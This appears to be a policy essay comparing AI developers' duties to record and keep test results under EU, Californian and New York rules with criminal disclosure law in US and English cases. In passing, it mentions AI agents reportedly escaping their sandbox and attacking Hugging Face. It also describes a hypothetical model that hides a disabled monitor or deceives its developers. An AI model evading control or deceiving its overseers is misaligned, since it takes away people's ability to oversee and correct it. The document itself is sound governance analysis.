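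California served its own subpoena on 29 September, as the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced, and sued on 16 November. The state mainly claims that OpenAI endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, it also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is right, California had none of the internal test records when it sued, and the METR and Redwood investigators, whom OpenAI had invited, had seen far more than the state had obtained by subpoena.

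No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, had published technical and independent reports, and had engaged constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published only 19 cases by mid-October, but the two counts may cover different things. One incident could involve several losses of control, and some losses may have been too minor to publish. An outsider would need the full list of incidents to reconcile the counts, and California says OpenAI has refused to describe the incidents in detail.

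## What European, Californian and New York law requires developers to record

The European Union, California and New York have each adopted rules that require developers of the most advanced AI models to assess the risk of very serious harm and to document at least part of that work. The rules have no separate category for exploratory testing, so whether a developer must record an informal test depends on the test's connection with the official risk assessment.

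### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how a company can meet those duties. The Code is voluntary. Companies may show that they comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A company that doesn't sign must still document its evaluations. The Code's documentation rule, Measure 10.1, covers duties that the Act itself imposes in an annex, according to the copy of *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* in AGORA, an online archive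 of AI laws.

The Code provides for informal testing in two places. Under Measure 1.2, a company that has signed the Code runs "lighter-touch model evaluations" at trigger points throughout a model's life. The company chooses these points, which might be dates, stages of development or amounts of training compute, and justifies them in its safety framework. The evaluations need not meet the Code's full quality standard, which requires sound methods, results that hold outside the test environment, and enough detail for others to reproduce them. The Code gives automated evaluations as an example. The 500 prompts that run against every checkpoint of Heron, the imaginary model, would count as lighter-touch evaluations if the company had made each checkpoint a trigger point.

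Measure 3.2 applies to the full risk assessment, which a signatory must complete at least before it puts a model on the market. The evaluations in that assessment must include "open-ended testing" to look for unexpected behaviours, the limits of a model's capabilities and emergent properties. Red-teaming is on the list of suitable methods. Some exploratory work is therefore compulsory, and at this stage it must meet the full quality standard. The afternoon that six colleagues spent attacking Heron would probably not meet that standard, because nobody counted the attempts.

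Measure 10.1 requires signatories to draw up "a detailed description of the model evaluations conducted pursuant to this Chapter", including results and strategies. They must keep it for at least ten years after the model goes on the market and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

Signatories must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model. It must contain the results of relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. If a model misbehaves in 2% of its answers, five random samples have about a 90% chance of containing no example. But signatories must also include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a much larger random sample.

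That last power affects how long companies should keep transcripts. Measure 10.1 requires only a description of an evaluation, but a company that has deleted the transcripts can't draw new samples from them. A careful signatory would therefore keep them for some time, even though the Code sets no period for this.

Another gap in the ten-year rule is that it counts from the day a model goes on the market, so it sets no clear period for a model that never does, such as the research prototype behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

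### Whether a scratch test counts

Suppose the AI Office asks for Heron's evaluation records, and the company leaves out the researcher's forty prompts about guessing passwords. Whether the company has broken Measure 10.1 depends on the meaning of the words "conducted pursuant to this Chapter".

On a narrow reading, those words cover only tests that a company runs to do what the Code requires. The researcher wrote her twenty-line script to follow up a hunch. She was not at a trigger point, and her result went into no risk assessment. The Code defines a model evaluation as "a systemic risk assessment technique", which hardly describes her script. If the drafters had wanted a description of every test, they could have left out the limiting words. Describing the results and strategy of every short script in detail would also take far longer than writing many of the scripts did. Another passage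 supports this reading by making the level of detail in documentation proportionate to the risk.

A broad reading relies on the same definition, which concerns a test's purpose and sets no required level of formality. Under Measures 1.2 and 3.2, the assessment continues throughout development and can include quick or open-ended tests. Password guessing is also relevant to cyber offence and loss of control, two of the four risks that every signatory must consider. (The others are harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.) Samwald and colleagues add that readers should interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Letting a company discard its most worrying result because nobody had scheduled the test would defeat that aim.

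The narrow reading fits the text better while the result stays in the researcher's notebook, because Measure 1.2 requires evaluations at trigger points, not a record of everything staff try between those points. That reading becomes much weaker once the company relies on the result. If a manager lets training continue because the rerun script produced no guesses, the script has become part of the risk assessment, and the Code separately requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in that assessment.

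The Model Report must include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", which isn't limited to evaluations conducted under the Code. If the forty prompts count as a model evaluation at all, the company might have to report an alarming result even though it had no duty to document the test that produced it. This is close to a content trigger, a rule that imposes a duty based on what a test found, regardless of the kind of test.

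The Code deals better with relabelling. Heron's persuasion evaluation began as part of the full assessment, so the company conducted it under the Code. Calling it a pilot after seeing a bad score would not change that. The company would still have to describe the run and would need a good argument for leaving the score out of the Model Report. It has more freedom over its routine checks because it sets the trigger points itself, but the AI Office receives the unredacted framework and can question a suspiciously short list of trigger points.

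### Incident records and the AI Office's powers

The Code has separate rules for serious incidents. A signatory must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights. The signatory must document the chain of events and the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs, and keep these records for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later.

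The Code's drafters say companies must prepare before anything goes wrong because, by the time a company learns of an incident, the relevant information is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented". This reasoning also strongly supports a duty to save exploratory tests, but the Code's tracking methods don't include saving logs of internal tests. They are mostly ways of watching a model after release, such as user feedback, bug bounties and police or media reports.

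Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties of model providers. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the main powers by article of the AI Act:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and obtain access to it |
| 93 | Order corrective measures |
| 101 | Impose fines |

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Asked about the OpenAI incidents on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

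Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Office may not have enough staff to make full use of the answers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed an AI model's help to get through the transcripts of that one incident. Gao also reports that Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

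### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers developers of "frontier models", defined as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Models trained with less computing power are excluded, however capable they are.

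SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. Heron's password guesses would matter under the law only if they bore on such a risk.

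Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and manage these risks. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish summaries of the assessments they carried out under the framework and their results, which they can do in a system card. The law sets no minimum length or level of detail for these summaries and doesn't require developers to publish the number of runs or the scores they discarded.

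Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The word "any" makes this duty wider than the duty to publish, which covers only assessments under the framework. But the law doesn't define "internal use", and it is unclear whether testing an unreleased model counts. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

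The only retention rule concerns redactions. A developer may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from a published document, but it must describe and justify the redaction where it can, and keep "the unredacted information" for five years. If the company behind Heron blacked out a paragraph about its persuasion evaluation, it would have to keep the original text, but not the transcripts that the paragraph summarised or the records of the run with the broken grader.

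SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This could apply to a developer that runs an evaluation five times and publishes only the most reassuring score. To prove a violation, the attorney general would need to know about the other four runs, but the law doesn't require the developer to keep records of them.

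Employees may fill part of this gap. The law protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. A member of the persuasion team could therefore report that managers had hidden a dangerous score, but without the saved run, the employee might have only their own account as evidence.

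One clause on incident reporting treats unplanned findings more strictly than planned ones. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Most kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death or bodily injury. But an incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, and its behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happened in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". For example, if Heron hides a disabled monitor from its developers during an ordinary coding experiment, and the risk is serious enough, the company must report it, but it need not if Heron does the same in a planned test of deception. The exception makes sense because a team that sets out to provoke deception will often succeed, but it also gives a developer a reason to describe a test afterwards as one designed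 to provoke deception.

The penalty for breaking SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law applies this penalty to missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements and breaches of a developer's own framework. The last category could create a record duty indirectly, because a company that promised in its framework to archive every evaluation transcript would have to do so. The company could later change the framework if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

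### New York's two versions

New York's law originally went further, with a rule specifically about test records. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which replaced almost the whole law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The first four rows below give the original rule phrase by phrase, and the last compares the bans on misleading statements.

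| Signed in December 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| "Record, as and when reasonably possible" | No equivalent |
| "retain for as long as the frontier model is deployed plus five years" | "retain the unredacted information for five years", which applies only to redacted material |
| "the specific tests and test results used in any assessment" | Published "summaries" of assessments and their results |
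| "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure" | No equivalent |
| No knowingly "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" | No "materially false or misleading statement", except for reasonable statements made in good faith |

The original rule would have required the company behind Heron to record the prompts, settings, grading method and results of its final persuasion evaluation. If Heron stayed in use for three years, the company would have had to keep these records for eight years. An investigator could then have checked whether the method supported the published conclusion, or repeated the test if the model was still available.

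Even this rule would have left out much exploratory testing, because it covered only tests "used in" an assessment that the law or the developer's own safety protocol required. The password script would have qualified only if someone relied on it in such an assessment. The persuasion run that the team relabelled as a pilot might not have been covered either, since the company could claim that it had used only the second run. A company that knowingly hid the first score could have violated the ban on misleading omissions, but it had no clear duty to preserve the evidence.

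The amended ban no longer mentions omissions. A summary that leaves out a bad result may still be misleading as a whole, so this change may matter less than it appears. The amended ban also drops the word "knowingly", so a developer that misleads readers through an honest but unreasonable mistake could break the new rule but not the old one.

The amendment also narrowed incident reporting. Under the original text, a "safety incident" included a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested, if this was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face would have been a strong candidate. The new version uses California's definition. Since the attack caused no deaths or catastrophic damage, it could probably qualify only through the clause on deceiving the developer.

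New York's amended RAISE Act still requires developers to publish a safety document, bans misleading statements and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait until it is certain. The amendment added a requirement for confidential summaries of risk from internal use, as in California's law, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that the Act, unlike California's law, has no whistleblower protection.

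Governor Hochul gave two reasons for changing the law. She objected that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She also wanted "a unified benchmark" with California, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment as a way to reduce "patchwork policy". Andrews' *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

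These are reasons for having similar laws in both states, but not reasons against requiring developers to keep test details. A developer can keep one set of records for every state, so a retention rule in New York would not have required a second set of tests. The complaint about specificity is stronger, because "sufficient detail" leaves unclear, for example, whether a developer must save the exact version of a grading program. Lawmakers could have fixed that by listing what to keep.

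The rule on test records seems to have disappeared because the negotiations started from a different text. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul opened with a near copy of SB 53, and the bill's sponsors had to bargain for each addition. They won back the 72-hour deadline, a requirement for more detailed safety plans and a new oversight office, but lost a ban on releasing unsafe models and a threshold based on computing costs instead of revenue. The article doesn't mention the rule among the gains or the losses.

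The new office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, could restore some of what the amendment removed. It can make rules to implement the law and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". These powers might let it require details of the tests behind each published summary. It is less certain that the office could make developers keep records they never have to report, because the provision mentions reporting and publication but not retention.

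### What each regime covers now

The following table applies the rules to four of Heron's tests, assuming the company has signed the Code and counts as a large developer in both states. It leaves out incident reports, which any of the tests could trigger if the model did something serious enough.

| Test | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
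| Scratch script | Disputed. Probably no duty unless the company relies on the result in its risk assessment | No specific duty to capture or keep it | Same as California |
| Informal red-teaming | A description kept for ten years if it forms part of the full assessment; otherwise disputed | Covered by a published summary if it forms part of an assessment under the framework; no duty to keep transcripts | Same as California |
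| Checkpoint check | A description kept for ten years if it runs at a trigger point | Covered by a published summary if it forms part of an assessment under the framework; no duty to keep scores or transcripts | Same as California |
| Release evaluation | A description kept for ten years, with results and at least five random samples sent to the AI Office | A published summary of the assessment and its results; redacted material kept for five years | Same as California; the 2025 version also required details for replication |

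## Criminal disclosure: a crime laboratory and the Post Office

Under the European, Californian and New York rules, the company behind Heron could probably throw away most records of its informal tests. Police and prosecutors have less freedom to discard unused material, which investigators gathered but the prosecution does not rely on. Like an AI developer's discarded runs, it includes failed tests, fruitless leads and results that did not fit. Courts in the United States and in England and Wales have spent decades working out what the prosecution owes the defence when it holds such material. US constitutional law concentrates on disclosure, while English law also requires investigators to record information in the first place.

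### Disclosure without much of a duty to keep

John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in murder, but testified that his companion had done the killing. His lawyer had asked to see the companion's statements, and prosecutors withheld the one in which the companion admitted to the killing. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that withholding favourable evidence after the defence has asked for it violates due process when the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecution acted in good faith. Later decisions extended the duty to some evidence that the defence had not requested, but never required prosecutors to hand over their whole file.

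Evidence is material in this sense if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the outcome. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court made that test harder for prosecutors to avoid. Louisiana had sentenced Curtis Kyles to death without disclosing early statements by eyewitnesses, statements by an informant and a printout of the licence numbers of cars near the scene. The court ruled that judges must weigh such items together, since each might look minor separately. It also ruled that a prosecutor "has a duty to learn of any favorable evidence" known to the police, so a prosecutor's office can't satisfy *Brady* by keeping its lawyers uninformed.

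These duties are of little use once the evidence is gone. *Arizona v. Youngblood*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1988, began when a man abducted and assaulted a ten-year-old boy in Tucson in 1983. Police refrigerated the hospital's swabs but not the boy's clothing, which they did not examine for over a year. By then the tests could not identify the attacker. The boy had identified Larry Youngblood from photographs. A jury convicted Youngblood despite expert testimony that prompt tests on properly stored samples might have cleared him completely.

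The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It ruled that losing "potentially useful evidence" does not violate due process unless the defendant can show that the police acted in bad faith. Bad faith depends on what the police knew about the evidence's value when they lost it. The majority reasoned that without this requirement, judges would have to guess what the missing evidence contained. It was also unwilling to impose on the police "an undifferentiated and absolute duty" to keep anything that might conceivably matter.

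Justice Stevens agreed with the result but thought the rule too broad. He pointed out that the police were still looking for the attacker when they failed to refrigerate the clothing, so they had at least as much reason to preserve it as the man they later accused. The trial judge had also told jurors they could infer that any lost evidence was unfavourable to the state. Because they convicted anyway, Stevens thought the evidence was very unlikely to have helped Youngblood.

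He was mistaken, as newer DNA tests cleared Youngblood in 2000, and a DNA database later led police to another man, who was convicted. The dissenting judges in 1988 had objected that the Constitution guarantees a fair trial, "not merely a 'good faith' try at a fair trial". Bernstein (1990), in *Fourteenth Amendment*, concluded that earlier cases did not support the majority's rule.

The combined effect is odd. An honest mistake does not excuse a prosecutor who withholds an important test result, but it does excuse the police if they let the sample spoil before anyone can get a result from it. A similar rule for AI developers would have almost no effect on automatic deletion. If software erases Heron's transcripts before anyone reads them, nobody at the company knows what they contained, and so nobody has acted in bad faith. (Civil courts have separate penalties for lost evidence, but these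 usually depend on whether the company should have expected a lawsuit.)

### Results that stayed in the bench notes

In North Carolina, analysts kept the important records, but the people who needed them did not see them. On 26 September 1991, police in Raleigh found Jacquetta Thomas's body and, nearby, Greg Taylor's vehicle. Taylor said he had been smoking crack cocaine in the area and his vehicle had got stuck in mud. In April 1993, a jury convicted him of murder, and the judge sentenced him to life in prison. The evidence included a report by Duane Deaver, an analyst at the State Bureau of Investigation (SBI), which described "chemical indications for the presence of blood" on the vehicle.

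Laboratories usually test for blood in two stages. A preliminary test is very sensitive, but substances other than blood can also make it positive. A confirmatory test takes longer but is less likely to give a false positive, according to the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services' *Blood & Bodily Fluids*. Deaver ran both on samples from Taylor's vehicle. The preliminary tests were positive and the confirmatory tests were negative. He wrote both sets of results in his bench notes, the working record an analyst keeps while testing, but put only the positive ones in his report.

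A negative confirmatory test does not prove that there was no blood, because a faint stain may contain enough blood for the first test but too little for the second. The results therefore left it uncertain whether there had been blood on the vehicle. Deaver accepted this in 2010, when he told a hearing that he could not say with "scientific certainty" that there had been, according to WRAL's *SBI agent*.

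Every sentence in his report was true. The National Institute of Justice's *Reporting Guidelines* give almost the same wording, with the word "presumptive" added, for a stain that has passed only a preliminary test. The report misled people because they could not know that a second test had contradicted the first. According to ABC11's *Questions remain about SBI's role in Taylor case*, one of Taylor's lawyers later said that a juror had considered the blood the most important evidence.

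Deaver said that he had followed SBI policy. "We were given the wording to use," he testified, according to WRAL's *Testimony concludes in Taylor innocence hearing*. The SBI's director, Robin Pendergraft, called this false. She cited a 1990 manual that told analysts to record "notes on all tests performed including results" and a final report, according to Nevada Appeal's *Judges free NC murder convict after 16 years*. But a former director later confirmed that the policy had existed, the Daily Herald reported. The manual and the policy could easily have coexisted, because the passage that Pendergraft cited told analysts to record every result in their notes, which Deaver had done, but did not tell them to repeat every result in the report.

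The prosecutor, Tom Ford, did not ask about negative results, and Deaver did not mention them. Ford said he first heard of them in July 2009, while the North Carolina Innocence Inquiry Commission, a state agency, was investigating the case. He then told the commission's staff where to find the notes, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Historical North Carolina Exoneration Almost Never Happened* (2025). Under *Kyles*, decided two years after Taylor's trial, Ford's ignorance would not have been an excuse.

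A North Carolina court had ruled in 1992 that laboratory notes should be available to the defence, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. But the defence had to request them, and a lawyer who reads a report that seems complete has little reason to do so.

On 17 February 2010, after Taylor had spent nearly 17 years in prison, three judges unanimously declared him innocent. Their decision, reproduced in the North Carolina Innocence Inquiry Commission's *Report to the 2011-12 Long Session of the General Assembly* (2011), gives no reasons. Other parts of the case against him had also collapsed, so the bench notes may not have been the only reason he was freed. But without those notes, by then 18 years old, it would have been very hard to show that the laboratory's report was incomplete.

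They survived partly by luck. In 2010 the Commission located evidence in seven other cases after officials had declared it missing. It also found that one police department had been routinely destroying evidence in breach of state law, apparently unintentionally.

### Counting the omissions

After Taylor's release, Attorney General Roy Cooper asked Chris Swecker and Michael Wolf, two former assistant directors of the FBI, to find out how often the laboratory had left out such results. They reviewed more than 15,000 case files from 1987 to 2003, according to WRAL's *Outside review finds flaws in 190 SBI prosecutions*. They looked for cases whose notes showed a positive preliminary test followed by a confirmatory test that was negative, inconclusive or without a result, and checked whether the final report mentioned the second test.

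Of 932 cases with at least one positive preliminary test, 230 had reports that omitted at least one unfavourable follow-up result, according to *Motion for Post-Conviction Discovery Regarding the State Bureau of Investigation*, a template for defence lawyers that cites the review page by page. Eight analysts had written the incomplete reports. Prosecutors never charged anyone in 40 of the 230 cases, which left 190 to re-examine, including three that had ended in executions.

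The motion's misreporting rate of nearly 25% is 230 divided by 932. But the 932 cases probably include many in which the confirmatory test also found blood, so there was no unfavourable result to leave out. If so, the share of unfavourable confirmatory results that went unreported was higher than 25%.

But the omissions may have harmed far fewer than 190 people. Swecker said that he and Wolf had used a very broad standard. In some cases the laboratory had tested hundreds of items and left out only one negative or inconclusive result. Comparing notes with reports allowed the reviewers only to count incomplete reports. They did not check whether prosecutors had used the reports at trial, and Swecker warned against concluding that anyone had been wrongfully convicted.

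Some omissions affected cases that never went to trial. In 1998 Derrick Allen, who faced a possible death sentence over the death of a two-year-old girl, accepted a plea bargain without admitting guilt. According to the motion, the prosecutor said at the sentencing hearing that the most damning evidence was blood on the child's underwear. The confirmatory tests for blood had been negative. Allen served more than 12 years before his release, and a judge dismissed the charges in December 2010.

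Swecker and Wolf also missed some cases. In March 2011, laboratory staff read files that the review had screened electronically and found the same problem in the cases of another 75 defendants, according to *An Independent Review of the SBI Forensic Laboratory* from the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services.

The review blamed vague policy, weak supervision and a lack of objectivity. The man who ran the blood-testing section for most of the period told the reviewers he saw the police as the main users of its reports. The motion, drawing on newspaper reports, also describes a bloodstain analyst who wrote in 2007 that "a bloody hand" had probably made a stain. After meeting the prosecutor, he changed this to "a pointed object, consistent with a knife". He gave the new report the old date and did not note that there had been an earlier version. Defence lawyers discovered the change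 before the trial, and the jury acquitted their client of murder.

The state's reforms were mostly about access to laboratory files. The laboratory scanned its old files into a database, and the state appointed an ombudsman to handle complaints, according to the *Ombudsman's Report* (2011) from the North Carolina Attorney General's Office. Prosecutors can now see all laboratory files online and pass them to the defence.

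### Five steps in English law

In England, the Court of Appeal quashed Judith Ward's convictions for IRA bombings in 1992, partly because government scientists had withheld experiments suggesting that dyes in boot polish could be mistaken for traces of explosive. Broad disclosure duties followed, and the police complained about the amount of work. Parliament responded with the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, which divides the work into stages. A Code of Practice under the Act sets out what investigators must do.

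| Step | Who does it | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Investigators | Information that may be relevant but that nobody has yet written down or stored |
| Retain | Investigators | All material that may be relevant |
| Schedule | A disclosure officer, who is responsible for the unused material | Relevant material that the prosecution does not expect to use |
| Reveal | The disclosure officer, to the prosecutor | The schedule, with copies of the items most likely to help the defence |
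| Disclose | The prosecutor, to the defence | Material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the prosecution's case or assisting the defence |

The test for the first two steps is very broad. Material may be relevant if it seems to have some bearing on an offence or person under investigation, or on the surrounding circumstances, unless it could not affect the case. Investigators must also pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect.

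For example, police investigating a burglary might suspect a man who drives a blue car. They question five neighbours. Four noticed nothing, but the fifth saw a stranger get into a red van. The police must write down all five answers at the time or as soon as practicable. The Code covers "negative information" and gives the example of people who say they saw nothing unusual.

Police must keep all five notes. If the case goes to trial in the Crown Court, the disclosure officer lists them on a schedule and gives the prosecutor a copy of the note about the van. The prosecutor has to disclose that note because it could help the defence. The prosecutor doesn't have to disclose the other four, but the defence sees them listed on the schedule. Once the defence has set out its case in a defence statement, it can ask a judge to order their disclosure.

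The prosecutor must also keep the decision under review until the case ends. If a new witness claims to have heard loud shouting that night, the four neighbours who noticed nothing become useful to the defence. The prosecutor can disclose what they said only because the police wrote it down before anyone could have known it would be useful. If a court sends the burglar to prison, police must keep the material at least until his release. After a lighter sentence, they must keep it for at least six months from the conviction.

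Much of what the police keep never reaches the defence. Sensitive material, such as an informant's name, goes on a separate schedule that the defence doesn't see. A judge can allow the prosecution to withhold this material even if it meets the disclosure test.

The ordinary schedule deals with the problem Taylor's lawyers had. They would have known what to ask for if they had seen an entry for "confirmatory blood test, negative". But investigators write the schedule and decide what counts as relevant, so the system still depends heavily on their honesty and care.

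### The Post Office prosecutions

Private prosecutors have the same disclosure duties under the Act, and investigators outside the police must have regard to the Code. The Post Office, a company owned by the British government, investigated and prosecuted its sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who run local branches. From 1999, sub-postmasters used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. If Horizon showed a cash shortfall in a branch, the Post Office generally demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster. By 2015 it had prosecuted more than 700 people for offences such as theft and false accounting.

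Since 2000, English courts had presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. For Horizon, most of that evidence was in records that sub-postmasters could not see. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors for its support staff, which the Post Office at first resisted disclosing in a civil case brought by about 550 sub-postmasters. Mr Justice Fraser ruled in 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that the original version was "not remotely robust". As in North Carolina, technical staff had written down the problems and kept the records, but the defendants did not get them.

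In July 2013, Second Sight, forensic accountants working for the Post Office, reported that the Post Office had told them about two Horizon faults affecting 76 branches. Simon Clarke, a barrister at the law firm that handled the Post Office's prosecutions, then advised that a Fujitsu engineer had given expert evidence without mentioning faults he knew about. On Clarke's recommendation, the Post Office began weekly conference calls so that staff from different departments could pool what they knew about problems with Horizon.

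On 2 August Clarke wrote another advice, about the calls themselves. He had heard that someone had ordered the minutes of an earlier call to be destroyed, and that the word used was "shredded". Some staff did not want to take minutes at all. He had also heard of advice that "If it's not minuted it's not in the public domain and therefore not disclosable." Clarke was repeating what others had told him, so his advice does not prove that anyone destroyed minutes.

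Clarke told the Post Office that this reasoning was wrong in criminal law. A prosecutor has a duty to record relevant information as well as to keep existing documents, so staff could not avoid disclosure by writing nothing down. He warned that a deliberate decision not to keep a record might amount to a conspiracy to pervert the course of justice. The convicted sub-postmasters' lawyers did not receive his advice until the appeals, more than seven years later.

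California's SB 53 has no equivalent duty to record, so an AI developer would not break it merely by deciding not to take minutes of a similar call about an alarming exploratory test.

In April 2021, in *Hamilton and Others v Post Office Ltd*, the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 of the 42 appellants. It found that the Post Office had known there were serious questions about Horizon's reliability but had failed to investigate them properly or disclose them. In effect, defendants had to prove that the computer was wrong without access to the records that might have shown it. The court concluded that these defendants could not have had fair trials and the prosecutions were "an affront to the conscience of the court". It dismissed the other three appeals because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those cases.

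Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by legislation in May 2024. In July 2025, a public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report, which covers the human impact and compensation. Williams puts the number of people convicted on Horizon evidence at about 1,000 and reports that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. He also found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, but that the company "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

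### Where the comparison with AI developers breaks down

Prosecutors must disclose evidence mainly because the defendant, whom they are asking a court to imprison, has a right to a fair trial. An AI developer that tests a model accuses nobody, and there is no single opponent with a claim to see the results. A court can also quash a conviction if the prosecution withheld evidence, but no order can fully undo the harm from a model that people have already used.

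Relevance is also harder for AI testers to judge. Police can compare each note with the particular offences and suspects in a case, but Heron's testers have no charge to compare theirs with. Almost any transcript could bear on some risk, so a duty to keep whatever "may be relevant" would mean keeping nearly everything. A developer would first need a list of risks, such as the four that the European Code of Practice requires signatories to consider, and even then an unexpected behaviour might not fit any of them.

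Taylor and the sub-postmasters depended on evidence that someone else controlled, and they suffered when it was incomplete. People affected by an AI model are often in the same position. Hugging Face, for example, could see the attack on its own systems but did not have OpenAI's earlier records of agents escaping from their sandbox.

The Post Office resembles an AI developer more closely than the police do. It was a company that depended on a complicated software system and had commercial reasons to defend it. Its power to prosecute made the consequences far worse, because people went to prison. But companies that cannot prosecute anyone also face pressure to keep quiet about faults in their products.

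The *Kyles* duty to learn also suits large organisations. The employee who writes Heron's system card is in much the same position as Tom Ford, because she works from summaries written by the people who ran the tests. If the company could rely on her ignorance, it would have an incentive to keep her ignorant. A similar rule would hold the company responsible for what its testers knew, whether or not they told her.

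Justice Stevens's point about incentives also applies to AI developers. While a model is in training, its developer usually wants to find its faults and has good reason to keep the evidence. Once the developer has announced a release date or told the public that the model is safe, the same evidence becomes a liability. It therefore makes sense to require developers to record each test as they run it, before anyone knows whether the result will be welcome.

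These similarities support duties to capture and retain records much better than they support a general duty to disclose them. The 1996 Act gives a defendant access to material that bears on the charge, but members of the public face no equivalent charge when a company tests a model.

### The cost of keeping everything relevant

The 1996 Act's broad retention duty now takes a great deal of work to apply, because police seize phones and computers that hold far more than the paper files of the 1990s. The British government asked Jonathan Fisher, a barrister, to review the system. His *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (2025) reports that the average case at the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes large and complex frauds, involves about five million documents. Reading them at one minute each, for eight hours a day and 220 days a year, would take one person about 47 years.

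Most of the cost comes after the documents are stored, when staff have to decide which ones are relevant, describe them on a schedule, check them against the disclosure test and remove personal details.

Fisher rejected giving the defence the "keys to the warehouse", meaning access to all the unused material, as a general way to save this work, and he kept the existing disclosure test. Handing over the files would leave the reading to defence lawyers, who usually have less money and fewer staff. He recommended closer supervision by judges in the largest cases and more use of software, including AI, to search and sort material.

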